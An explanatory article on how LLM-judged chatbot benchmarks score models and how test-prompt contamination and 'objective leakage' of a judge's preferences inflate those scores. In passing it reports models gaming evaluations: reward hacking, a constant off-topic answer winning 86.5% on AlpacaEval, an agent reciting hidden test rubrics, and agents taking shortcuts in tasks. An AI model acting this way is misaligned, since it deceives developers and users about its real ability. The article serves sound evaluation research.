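# Objective leakage and test-set contamination in automated chatbot benchmarks

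## How does an automated chatbot benchmark produce a score?

An automated chatbot benchmark gives a chatbot a fixed set of open-ended prompts, such as "write a cover letter" or "explain this error message", and has a large language model (LLM), rather than people, grade the responses. The grading model is called an LLM judge, or judge for short. Developers like these benchmarks because they can run them repeatedly while building a model. AlpacaEval, one of the best known, costs less than $10 a run and takes about three minutes, according to its documentation, whereas its makers paid crowd workers about $300 per thousand comparisons.

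A score on an automated chatbot benchmark can mislead in at least two ways. The model may have trained on the benchmark's own prompts, which is called test-set contamination. It may also have learned the preferences of the judge that will score it, which is called objective leakage and can happen without any exposure to the prompts. Where each problem can arise depends on how the benchmark produces its score.

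### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Suppose one prompt is a request for a polite email declining an invitation. The model under test answers it, and so does a baseline model that is the same for every model on the leaderboard. In version 2.0 the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. Its answers are already saved, so only the model under test needs to generate new ones.

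The benchmark then puts the two answers into a prompt for the judge, in random order because judges tend to favor one position. The judge is also GPT-4 Turbo, so it compares every leaderboard model's answers with answers from its own model. In the first version of AlpacaEval, the judge just picked a winner. Version 2.0 instead uses the probability the judge assigns to each answer. If the judge assigns 70% to the tested model's email and 30% to the baseline's, the prompt counts as 0.7 of a win. Two identical answers count as half a win each.

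The average over all the prompts is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

$$\text{winrate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, $x$ is a prompt, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two models' answers to it. The judge $f$ takes the prompt and both answers and returns a number between 0 and 1, its preference for $z_m$. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts, and the factor of 100 converts it to a percentage. If the judge's preferences for a model add up to 241.5 over the 805 prompts, the model's win rate is 30%. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models changes a win rate of 30% to 70%.

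Averaging over 805 prompts keeps the score fairly steady, but standard errors on AlpacaEval's original leaderboard run up to 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. By default, the leaderboard now shows a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been the same length.

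### Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly simple. Arena-Hard was an attempt to find harder ones automatically. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that users had typed into a public chatbot site, sorted them into about 4,000 topics, and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded the low-rated prompts and topics, then drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics, for a total of 500.

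The scoring differs from AlpacaEval's in several details. The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then compares the two answers and returns one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". It judges each prompt twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, for 1,000 judgments per model. Verdicts of "significantly better" count more than narrower ones. A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts each comparison from the difference in strengths, then converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline, GPT-4-0314.

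The second version of Arena-Hard uses the same design with different components. It has separate sets of hard technical prompts and creative-writing prompts, each with its own baseline (OpenAI's o3-mini for the technical prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative ones). Its default judge is GPT-4.1, and it has a built-in correction for answer length.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 reads two-turn conversations and grades each answer on a scale from 1 to 10, without comparing it to a baseline. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (LMSYS, 2023) added MT-Bench to the LMSYS leaderboard.

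### The human votes that the benchmarks try to predict

LMSYS also ran Chatbot Arena, the site that supplied Arena-Hard's prompts. A visitor to the site types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings implies how often one should beat the other. Chatbot Arena began as a research project at UC Berkeley and later became LMArena, which its operators shortened to Arena in January 2026, when it counted more than 5 million monthly users.

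It is still in use. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for the week to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488. The top models score close together. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 39 points means that voters would prefer the leader to Kimi K3 about 56% of the time.

Collecting votes from real people costs too much and takes too long for a developer who wants to compare ten versions of a model in the same day. Automated benchmarks try to predict those votes faster and less expensively. Dubois and colleagues treat the Arena as a "silver standard" because it was the largest public source of human judgments they had, though they concede that internet users may reward surface features over accuracy.

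The usual evidence for an automated benchmark is its rank correlation with the Arena, which equals 1 when the two put the models in exactly the same order. Dubois and colleagues report 0.94 for AlpacaEval's plain win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one, over 38 models. Li and colleagues report 98.6% for Arena-Hard. But when they compared the benchmarks on 20 of the Arena's top models, the rank correlations were 0.93 for Arena-Hard, 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.90 for MT-Bench. Part of the drop is probably because strong models are close in quality and hard to rank, whereas almost any test can separate a strong model from a weak one.

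The correlation describes only the models that existed when it was computed. If a developer later builds a model to suit the judge, the correlation is no evidence about that model.

### The judge as answer key

Many well-known benchmarks have an answer key, so a program can check the answer to a multiple-choice science question or a maths problem without assessing its style. An email declining an invitation can be written well in thousands of ways, and none of them is the correct answer. An automated chatbot benchmark therefore uses a judge to decide which of two answers is better, and the judge's preferences replace the answer key.

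The benchmark's makers want to measure the human preference between $z_m$ and $z_b$, but the formula averages $f$, the judge's prediction of that preference. The judge gap is the difference between the judge's score and the score that the people whose preferences it predicts would give on the same prompts.

AlpacaEval tested how well automated judges predict human preferences by collecting four human opinions on each of about 650 prompts. The original GPT-4 judge matched the majority opinion 69.2% of the time. A single human matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, and a rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2%. The judge scored higher than the single human because it mostly repeats its own verdicts, while people often disagree with one another on these pairs of answers. Comparing the most common of four judge verdicts with the most common of four human verdicts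 removes some of the noise, but the two still differed on 28.4% of the prompts. AlpacaEval describes that figure as an overestimate because four opinions are few. Even so, some of the disagreement looks systematic, and a model can pick up a systematic preference during training.

A developer who wants a higher score, or who raises it by accident, can do so through any of four parts of the benchmark:

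- The prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both publish theirs, so the prompts can end up in training data, whether or not anybody puts them there on purpose.
- The baseline answers. These show exactly what the tested model has to beat on each prompt.
- The judging instructions. Arena-Hard's tell the judge to look for answers that are helpful, relevant and concise, to consider creativity where it matters, and to note missing information. A shortened form of them appears in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which tests how Arena-Hard's results change with the judge.
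- The judge itself. Each benchmark names its default judge, and while that model is on sale a developer can send it any two answers to any prompt and read off which it prefers.

An ordinary exam has nothing quite like the last of these. If a student had access to the examiner, they could learn the examiner's preferences from practice essays on unrelated subjects, and would then do better on the exam without having seen any of its questions.

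### How training can carry preferences into a model

Four common methods can move a model toward the taste of a judge.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example prompts paired with finished answers, so that it learns to write similar answers. Often another language model writes the examples. That model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model. Qu, Han and colleagues explain in *LSC-DPO* (2026) that DPO needs no separate model to score answers.

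Reinforcement learning from a reward model uses a separate scorer. Developers train the reward model to predict which answers people or judges prefer, then have the chatbot write answers and adjust it toward the ones that score well. They usually also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point.

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a prompt and a scorer picks the one to submit. The model itself doesn't change. One entry on AlpacaEval's leaderboard, Samba-CoE-v0.2-best-of-16, has the method in its name.

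The preferences come from the teacher in supervised fine-tuning, the labeller in DPO, and the scorer in the other two methods. A language model can do all of these jobs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes learning from a reward model or an LLM judge as still the main way to train models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Chatbot benchmarks consist of the same kind of tasks.

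The effect on scores can be large. Qu and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 6.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, after supervised fine-tuning. One round of direct preference optimization (DPO) raised it to 19.2%. A reader can't tell from the win rate alone whether a model has improved or has moved closer to the judge's preferences.

### Which benchmarks and judges remain in use in late 2026

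OpenAI is retiring the models that judge some chatbot benchmarks. Its *Deprecations* page lists two shutdown dates, 26 March and 23 October 2026, for gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judges AlpacaEval 2.0. Both dates have passed. OpenAI says it will shut down GPT-4.1, the default judge for Arena-Hard's second version, on 14 January 2027. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu, AlpacaEval's official leaderboard has not been updated since 27 December 2024, so it includes none of the leading models of the past two years.

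Researchers still use the prompts, mostly to compare training methods on small models, but they choose their own judges. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) uses AlpacaEval's prompts with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and new judging instructions. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) scores Arena-Hard twice, once with GPT-4.1 and once with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses two open-weight judges on all three benchmarks. An "AlpacaEval score" from late 2026 may therefore share little with one from 2024 except the prompts.

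A model's Arena-Hard score can depend heavily on the judge. Qu and colleagues wanted to add the benchmark to their own tests, but the original judge was no longer available, so they had GPT-4.1 score a set of published Llama-3-8B models on the first version's prompts. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 26.4%. Every model with further preference training scored lower, including the DPO model at 16.3%, although such training generally raises scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The ranking of the models also differed substantially from the one earlier papers had reported with the old judge. Because the experiment included no human votes, it cannot show which judge is closer to human preferences. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results.

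Open-weight judges can't be retired, because no company can switch them off. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for repeatable evaluations of this kind, uses one, Google's Gemma 4 31B. But open-weight judges are also easier to train against, because a developer can run a downloaded copy as often as the hardware allows.

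## How does leaking the judge's preferences differ from leaking the test prompts?

A developer can train a model against a downloaded copy of the judge without seeing the benchmark's prompts, while another might accidentally include all 805 AlpacaEval prompts in the training data and never use the judge. Both models could end up with win rates that overstate how much people like their answers, and a leaderboard reader would need more scores than a benchmark normally reports to tell the two cases apart.

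### Splitting an inflated score in two

Three scores are enough to start with, all of them win rates against the same baseline.

- $S_J(T)$ is the model's score from judge $J$ on the public prompts $T$. This is the leaderboard figure.
- $S_J(D)$ is its score from the same judge on fresh, unpublished prompts $D$ from the same source as $T$.
- $S_H(D)$ is its score on those fresh prompts from $H$, the people whose preferences the judge stands for.

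The benchmark's makers want to know $S_H(D)$ and publish $S_J(T)$. The difference between the two is the inflation. Adding and subtracting $S_J(D)$ splits it into two parts:

$$S_J(T) - S_H(D) = [S_J(T) - S_J(D)] + [S_J(D) - S_H(D)]$$

The first bracket measures test-set contamination by changing the prompts while keeping the same judge. A model that does better on the public prompts than on equivalent new ones has probably gained something from those particular prompts. The second bracket measures the judge gap by replacing the judge with people while keeping the same prompts, which the model can't have seen.

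Some of the judge gap has nothing to do with leakage. A judge might overrate every model that writes in bullet points, including models whose developers have never heard of it. Objective leakage is the part of the judge gap that exceeds the gap of a comparable model that nobody tuned toward $J$. With $m$ for the tuned model and $c$ for the comparable one, the control:

$$\text{objective leakage} = [S_J^m(D) - S_H^m(D)] - [S_J^c(D) - S_H^c(D)]$$

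Here, a model counts as "tuned toward $J$" if it was trained on the judge's own writing, on the judge's verdicts, or on a reward model that tends to agree with the judge. It also counts if the developer picked it from twenty versions because it had the best judge score. The developer doesn't have to intend to tune the model toward the judge.

### A worked example

The two models in this example are invented, and so are their scores.

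| | Judge, public prompts | Judge, fresh prompts | People, fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 60 | 57 | 48 |
| Control model | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The tuned model's leaderboard score is 12 points higher than the score people would give it. Three of those points are contamination, because they disappear when the prompts change (60 − 57). The other 9 are the judge gap (57 − 48). The control model has a judge gap of 1 point (50 − 49), which is bias common to both models. Subtracting that point leaves 8 points of objective leakage.

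On the leaderboard, the tuned model leads by 10 points, although people slightly prefer the control. The lead consists of 3 points from contamination plus 8 from objective leakage, minus the 1 point by which the tuned model is actually worse. If its developer removed every benchmark prompt from the training data and changed nothing else, the model would still lead by 7 points.

Real measurements would be noisier than this. If each of the judge's two scores for the tuned model had a standard error of 1.7 points, the largest on AlpacaEval's original leaderboard, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a 3-point estimate of contamination could easily be due to chance.

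### What counts as a fair comparison

The first bracket is only as good as the fresh prompts. Image recognition researchers learned this when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of two benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

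Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on their new ImageNet test because its images were slightly harder, not because a decade of tuning had overfit the models to the old test images. Overfitting should have made newer models' gains shrink on the new test, but each point of accuracy they had gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. They split the drop into an adaptivity gap (the model has adapted to the test items), a distribution gap (the new items differ in kind) and a generalization gap (chance). The bracket $S_J(T) - S_J(D)$ combines all three.

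Harder prompts need not lower the win rate on a judged benchmark, because the baseline model has to answer them too. The control model provides a further check on difficulty. In the example, it scores 50 on both sets, so the fresh prompts don't seem to be harder for models of its kind. If it had dropped by 2 points, only 1 point of the tuned model's 3-point drop would look like contamination.

The second bracket needs human scores, and it needs the right control. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, faced nearly the same problem in measuring self-preference. A judge that rates its own answers above other models' answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. A judge that rates its own answers higher than people do may simply be lenient with everyone. Their solution was a regression that estimates leniency and favouritism separately. Without its terms for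 model families and for the different aspects of quality, it is roughly

$$\tilde{S} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma$$

Here $\tilde{S}$ is the judge's rating, $S$ is the human rating, $\delta$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta$ is how strongly its ratings follow the human ones. The bonus $\gamma$ applies only to the judge's own answers. In one illustration, Spiliopoulou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.8, $\gamma$ to 0.25 and $\delta$ to zero. The judge then gives an answer that people rate at 0.5 a rating of 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. On 5,364 real answers from nine models, they found a positive bonus for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a negative one for Llama 3 8B.

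If $\gamma$ applies to the tuned model's answers instead of the judge's own, it becomes objective leakage. Subtracting the control's gap from the tuned model's gap cancels $\delta$, but it leaves

$$\gamma + (\beta - 1)(S_H^m - S_H^c)$$

So the control's human score has to be close to the tuned model's. In the example the two scores differ by 1 point, and a $\beta$ of 0.8 would shift the estimate by only 0.2. If the tuned model's human score were 20 points higher, the same $\beta$ would hide 4 points of leakage.

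The best control also starts from the same model as the tuned one and gets the same training, except for the judge's part in it. This matters because judges tend to over-endorse models whose mistakes resemble their own. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency in a comparison of 18 models from six families, with a correlation of about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Two models can share mistakes because they learned from the same web pages or because both saw the same leaked benchmark, and you can't tell which from their agreement alone.

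### How the names relate

The nearest established term to "objective leakage" is "preference leakage", which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define in *Preference Leakage*. In their definition, a generator writes training data, a student learns from it, and a judge scores the student's answers. Preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator gives those answers a higher average score than an unrelated judge of comparable ability would. The judge and the generator are related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other by training, or if they belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

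The leakage Li and colleagues describe is narrower than objective leakage, since the preferences have to arrive through data from a related model. They measure it by comparing one judge with another, whereas the judge gap compares a judge with people. Suppose two unrelated judges both overrate long answers, and a developer trains a model to be long-winded. Comparing the judges would not reveal the problem, because both inflate the score equally, but comparing either of them with people would. The advantage of comparing judges with each other is that it needs no human votes.

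Reward hacking is the better-known term for a model earning a high reward in a way the reward's designer didn't want. It concerns how a model earns its reward, while objective leakage concerns a later test score. The two coincide when the same judge supplies the reward and marks the test. If a model instead exploits quirks of a reward model that the benchmark's judge doesn't share, its reward hacking adds little to its benchmark score. Objective leakage can also occur without any reward, as when a student model picks up its teacher's phrasing from supervised fine-tuning and scores well with the teacher as judge. Both are related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

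*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes contamination during a test run from "grader gaming". A manipulation is contamination if it gives the system information about the answer, and grader gaming if it only changes how the scorer treats an answer the system has already settled on. This distinction works well for a maths problem but less well for an email declining an invitation, where the benchmark has no answer apart from what the judge likes. In that case, a model that has learned the judge's preferences has learned about both the answer and the grader.

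### One leak belongs to the prompts, the other to the judge

A model that has memorised an excellent reply to one AlpacaEval prompt gains nothing from it on an unrelated request. Replacing the prompts therefore removes the advantage, but replacing only the judge may not, because a good memorised answer could score well with any judge.

Unlike test-set contamination, objective leakage is not reduced by replacing the prompts. If a model has been trained to produce the confident openings and tidy headings that a judge prefers, they will raise its scores on new prompts as much as on old ones. Replacing the judge does help, to the extent that the new judge has different preferences.

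The difference matters because the standard defence is to keep the test private. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to which remedy fails against each, and they argue chiefly that a private test set prevents only one of them, the presence of test items in the training data. It doesn't stop a model from learning the documents behind the items, the later outcome of an event it is supposed to predict, or the general pattern of the questions. Nor does it stop an agent from finding the answers during the test. On a chatbot benchmark, private prompts would bring $S_J(T)$ down to $S_J(D)$ and leave the judge gap unchanged.

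*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, reports the extreme case, in which a constant answer unrelated to the prompt reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

A common check for overfitting also misses objective leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", in which test examples enter training, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises for a benchmark without them, for example by guessing what a grader rewards. It identifies benchmaxxing by a high score that doesn't transfer to altered or newly written versions of the test. This check is reasonable for a coding benchmark, where a program decides whether the code works. But a chatbot that has learned the judge's preferences will keep its high score on new prompts as long as the same judge marks them, so a developer who relies on this check could wrongly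 conclude that the model hasn't overfitted.

### Why leaked prompts alone help so little

On a benchmark with an answer key, a leaked item usually includes its answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes dozens of models trained from scratch on text that contained varying numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. Scores rose with the number of copies, and steeply at around 100. AlpacaEval prompts have no worked solutions, so a model that sees "write a polite email declining an invitation" in its training data learns little more than that someone made this request.

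*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tested what happens when questions leak without their answers, using 25 text classification tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. One copy of a language model trained on the test texts without their labels, while another trained on the same number of texts from the same task that were not in the test. Both copies then learned from the same labelled examples and took the same test.

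Training on extra text clearly raised scores, by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points depending on the model and the amount of data. Whether the text came from the test made no measurable difference. Its average effect ranged from −0.39 to +0.48 points, with scores slightly higher on 12 tasks and slightly lower on 13. Dubey then trained GPT-2 on the texts twice, enough to overfit, and separately gave the larger Mistral 7B whole prompts with instructions. Neither change produced an advantage from test text. On one task, a contamination detector correctly flagged the model that had seen the test texts (p = 0.015), even though its score was not detectably inflated.

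*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as a leak of information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test example. Training on the test inputs alone generally doesn't count. Under that definition, publishing the prompts of a benchmark with no labels would cause almost no contamination. A broader definition that counts the prompts themselves is therefore more useful for chatbots, though it means that some contamination is harmless. Palavalli and colleagues also found that, on summarisation and question answering, training GPT-2 Large on other examples of the same task often helped as much as training it on the test examples.

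It is safer to conclude that leaking the test prompts helps a model little than that it doesn't help at all. *LatestEval* (2023) cites a finding by Li, Guerin and Lin that contamination can raise a score even when it doesn't give away the answer. Dubey's null result comes from sorting news articles, which is very different from writing essays, so it may not carry over to chatbots. Dubey also cautions that even if test prompts are no more useful than similar prompts, a model trained on either may beat one trained on neither without being any better at people's actual tasks.

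### When a developer uses the prompts and the judge together

Leaked prompts become much more useful to a developer when paired with answers the judge prefers. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to each public prompt, has the judge compare each one with the baseline's answer, and fine-tunes the model on the winners. In that single training run, the model memorises some of the winning answers, which helps only on those prompts, and also learns what the winning answers have in common, which helps on all prompts.

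The equation still holds, but its labels become less exact. With a fourth score, $S_H(T)$, from people on the public prompts, the inflation can be split in the other order:

$$S_J(T) - S_H(D) = [S_J(T) - S_H(T)] + [S_H(T) - S_H(D)]$$

Let people give the invented tuned model 49 on the public prompts. They see an improvement of only 1 point there over the fresh prompts, while the judge sees 3. The total is still 12, but this version attributes 1 point to the prompts and 11 to the judge, where the original attributed 3 and 9. The 2 points that move belong to answers that please this judge on these prompts. Calling them contamination or objective leakage is a matter of bookkeeping. (If people had given the model 51 on the public prompts, the two versions would agree.)

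Choosing a model by its benchmark score also blurs the split, even when no prompt enters the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists three ways for the evaluation signal to reach a model: training and test samples may come from a common source, test samples may be near-duplicates of training samples, or a developer may query the same held-out test repeatedly. Running AlpacaEval on twenty versions of a chatbot and releasing the top scorer is an example of the third. The winner will probably suit those 805 prompts slightly better than other prompts, and that judge slightly better than people, which would enlarge both brackets. The first bracket then measures any adaptation to the public prompts, with training on them as the extreme case.

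### Rubrics, baseline answers and practice

Some kinds of exposure are harder to classify, but for most of them it helps to ask whether the score gain would carry over to new prompts.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos et al., 2023) uses the term guideline contamination for a model's exposure to the instructions that human annotators followed when labelling a dataset. Arena-Hard's published judging instructions, which favour concise answers, are the chatbot equivalent. They apply to every prompt, so any gain from them carries over to fresh prompts and can't appear in the first bracket. Whether that gain counts as objective leakage depends on whether people share the judge's preference. If they like concise answers as much as the judge does, $S_H(D)$ rises along with $S_J(D)$ and the judge gap stays the same.

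A rubric for a single task is information about the grader, but it is useless on any other task, so a model's knowledge of it is a sign of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, in which the agent has to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check the ranges of four voices, which the task's instructions never mention. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges.

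**Reference answers and baseline answers.** A reference answer belongs to one prompt, and training on it is contamination. Palavalli and colleagues would say the same of an alternative correct answer, such as a different summary of the same book. Training on the 805 baseline answers that AlpacaEval publishes causes both contamination and preference leakage. A model that reproduced them word for word would score exactly 50%, far above the 6.8% that Qu and colleagues measured for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The copied answers would be no use on new prompts. But GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the answers and served as the judge, so a model trained on them also learns the judge's style, which does carry over to new prompts.

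Developers commonly train chatbots on requests that resemble a benchmark's. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) say this is "not a malpractice", but show that it can badly distort comparisons. Among 56 base models, those from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with equal computing power by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When they gave every model the same practice on each kind of task, the differences shrank to about half a point, which shows that most of the newer models' apparent advantage came from practice.

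On a chatbot benchmark, practice of this kind can raise all three scores, $S_J(T)$, $S_J(D)$ and $S_H(D)$. If it raises them equally, neither bracket changes. If the judge wrote or graded the practice answers, the judge's scores may rise more than the human score, and the excess is objective leakage.

Angulo and colleagues are stricter about practice. They count it as "distributional" contamination when a model does well because a question's pattern is familiar but fails when the names or numbers change. The evaluator is supposed to choose the changes before scoring and report results for both versions.

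Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, describe a related problem they call "biased overtraining", in which a developer improves a model in the domains that benchmarks test, neglects the rest, and then advertises it as a good all-rounder. Their benchmark, ArxivRollBench, draws new private questions from recent research papers every six months. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps, or choose the passage that comes next. After each round the questions become public and are never used again.

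Liang and colleagues measure contamination and biased overtraining separately. They measure contamination by comparing a model's public score $P$ with its private score $C$ in the same domain, using the formula $2(P - C)/(P + C)$. Scores of 60 and 57 would give about 0.05. The public and private tests are quite different, so Recht and colleagues' warning about unequal difficulty applies even more here. They measure biased overtraining by the spread of a model's scores across the private tests, reasoning that an unbalanced model will do well in some domains and poorly in others.

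The equation for chatbot benchmarks has no counterpart to that spread, because all three scores come from one source of prompts. A developer could train a chatbot on emails and essays until it gave bad tax advice, and $S_J(T)$, $S_J(D)$ and $S_H(D)$ might still be identical. The benchmark score would then be accurate for requests like the benchmark's own, but it would poorly predict how well the chatbot answers tax questions.

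## What does training on the test prompts, or on prompts like them, do to the score?

Many of AlpacaEval's prompts appear in public training data. Before training its Tulu 3 chatbots, the Allen Institute for AI searched popular chat datasets for benchmark items. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that 46.5% of AlpacaEval's prompts were in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. Another dataset, ShareGPT, is a set of conversations that users posted online, and it contained 19.2% of the prompts. The second OpenAssistant dataset, which volunteers wrote, contained 18.3%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a developer who trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M without filtering it would have trained on about 374 of them, probably without knowing.

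### How prompts get into training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists four ways that test items or similar questions can get into training data. A web crawler can copy a benchmark's own files, or it can copy the questions from blog posts and teaching materials. Fine-tuning datasets can include benchmark-like questions and answers. Some developers also add test items on purpose.

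Careful developers have already taken the third route by accident. The Tulu 2 team, which built an earlier version of the same chatbots, used a public preference dataset called UltraFeedback for DPO. They then found that it contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) therefore leaves TruthfulQA out of any comparison that involves a model trained on UltraFeedback.

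Language models that write training data can also reproduce test items in it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding exercises generated by an OpenAI model, and found rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

Chat logs probably contain benchmark prompts, because people try out new chatbots with prompts they have seen elsewhere. Anyone who runs a benchmark through a company's API also sends that company every prompt, and the company may keep them.

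### How overlap filters look for them

Most filters look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, describes a two-stage filter. The first stage finds every training sample that shares a run of eight tokens with a benchmark prompt. The second adds up all the overlapping stretches of at least five tokens and removes the sample if they cover more than half of the prompt. For a 40-token prompt, the filter would remove a training sample that shares stretches of 12 and 10 tokens but keep one that shares a single stretch of 15. Xu, Turki and colleagues still matched n-grams for the latest version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), checking their data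 against 595 benchmarks and reviewing the matches by hand for false positives.

The Allen Institute's filter, which other developers have adopted, can search for exact copies of a prompt or for shared n-grams. *Optimsyn* (2026) used it to search for shared five-token n-grams, with a threshold of 30% of the test prompt.

Neither rule suits short chat prompts well. The prompt "Write a polite email declining an invitation" has seven words. If each word is one token, it contains no run of eight tokens, so the Apertus filter would miss even an exact copy. The five-token rule would catch the copy, but it would also flag "write a polite email declining a job offer", because the first five words cover 71% of the test prompt. Whether the second request counts as contamination is debatable.

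*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing training data, had the same difficulty with longer items. A threshold of 20% overlap may produce many false positives, while a threshold of 80% may miss contaminated samples. It also found that flagged items don't necessarily inflate a score. On most of its benchmarks, the model scored about the same on the full test as on the items with little overlap. On BoolQ and SQuAD, two reading tests with many flagged items, the model scored slightly higher on the less contaminated items.

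### What rephrased test items did in 2023

An n-gram filter can miss a reworded test item, and Yang and colleagues measured how much training on such items could raise a model's score. They had a language model paraphrase three benchmarks. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the arithmetic stayed the same. They then fine-tuned Meta's small open Llama 2 models on the paraphrases.

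Training raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a school maths test, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The coding version of the same model went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on MMLU questions translated into Chinese, with the answer options left in English, raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the English test to 93.7%.

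These gains are close to the largest that contamination could produce. For MMLU, the models trained on the test items 16 times, whereas a leaked item in ordinary training data may appear once among billions of sentences. The paraphrases also kept the correct answers, and AlpacaEval's prompts have no correct answers.

Yang and colleagues tested several filters on pairs of MMLU questions, half of them true paraphrases. The n-gram filter caught none of the paraphrases, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the procedure for writing them reworded each question until a filter of this kind no longer flagged it. Filters that compare embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) did better, but no single threshold worked for every subject. A threshold strict enough for abstract algebra, where the questions look alike, missed paraphrases in sociology.

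Their own method uses embeddings to find the training samples nearest to each test item, then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is the same question reworded. It scored at least 0.94 on every MMLU subject, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In real datasets, it found paraphrases of 15.4% of the MATH test set in MathInstruct, a popular maths training set, but of only 0.5% of MMLU in each of two general instruction datasets.

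### SWE-bench Verified, a test with an answer key

The clearest recent case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that gives a model real issues from public software projects and uses each project's own tests to check whether the model has fixed them. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it, for two reasons that Landgrebe and Smith (2026) summarise in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, and 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited had serious flaws, including tests that rejected working code.

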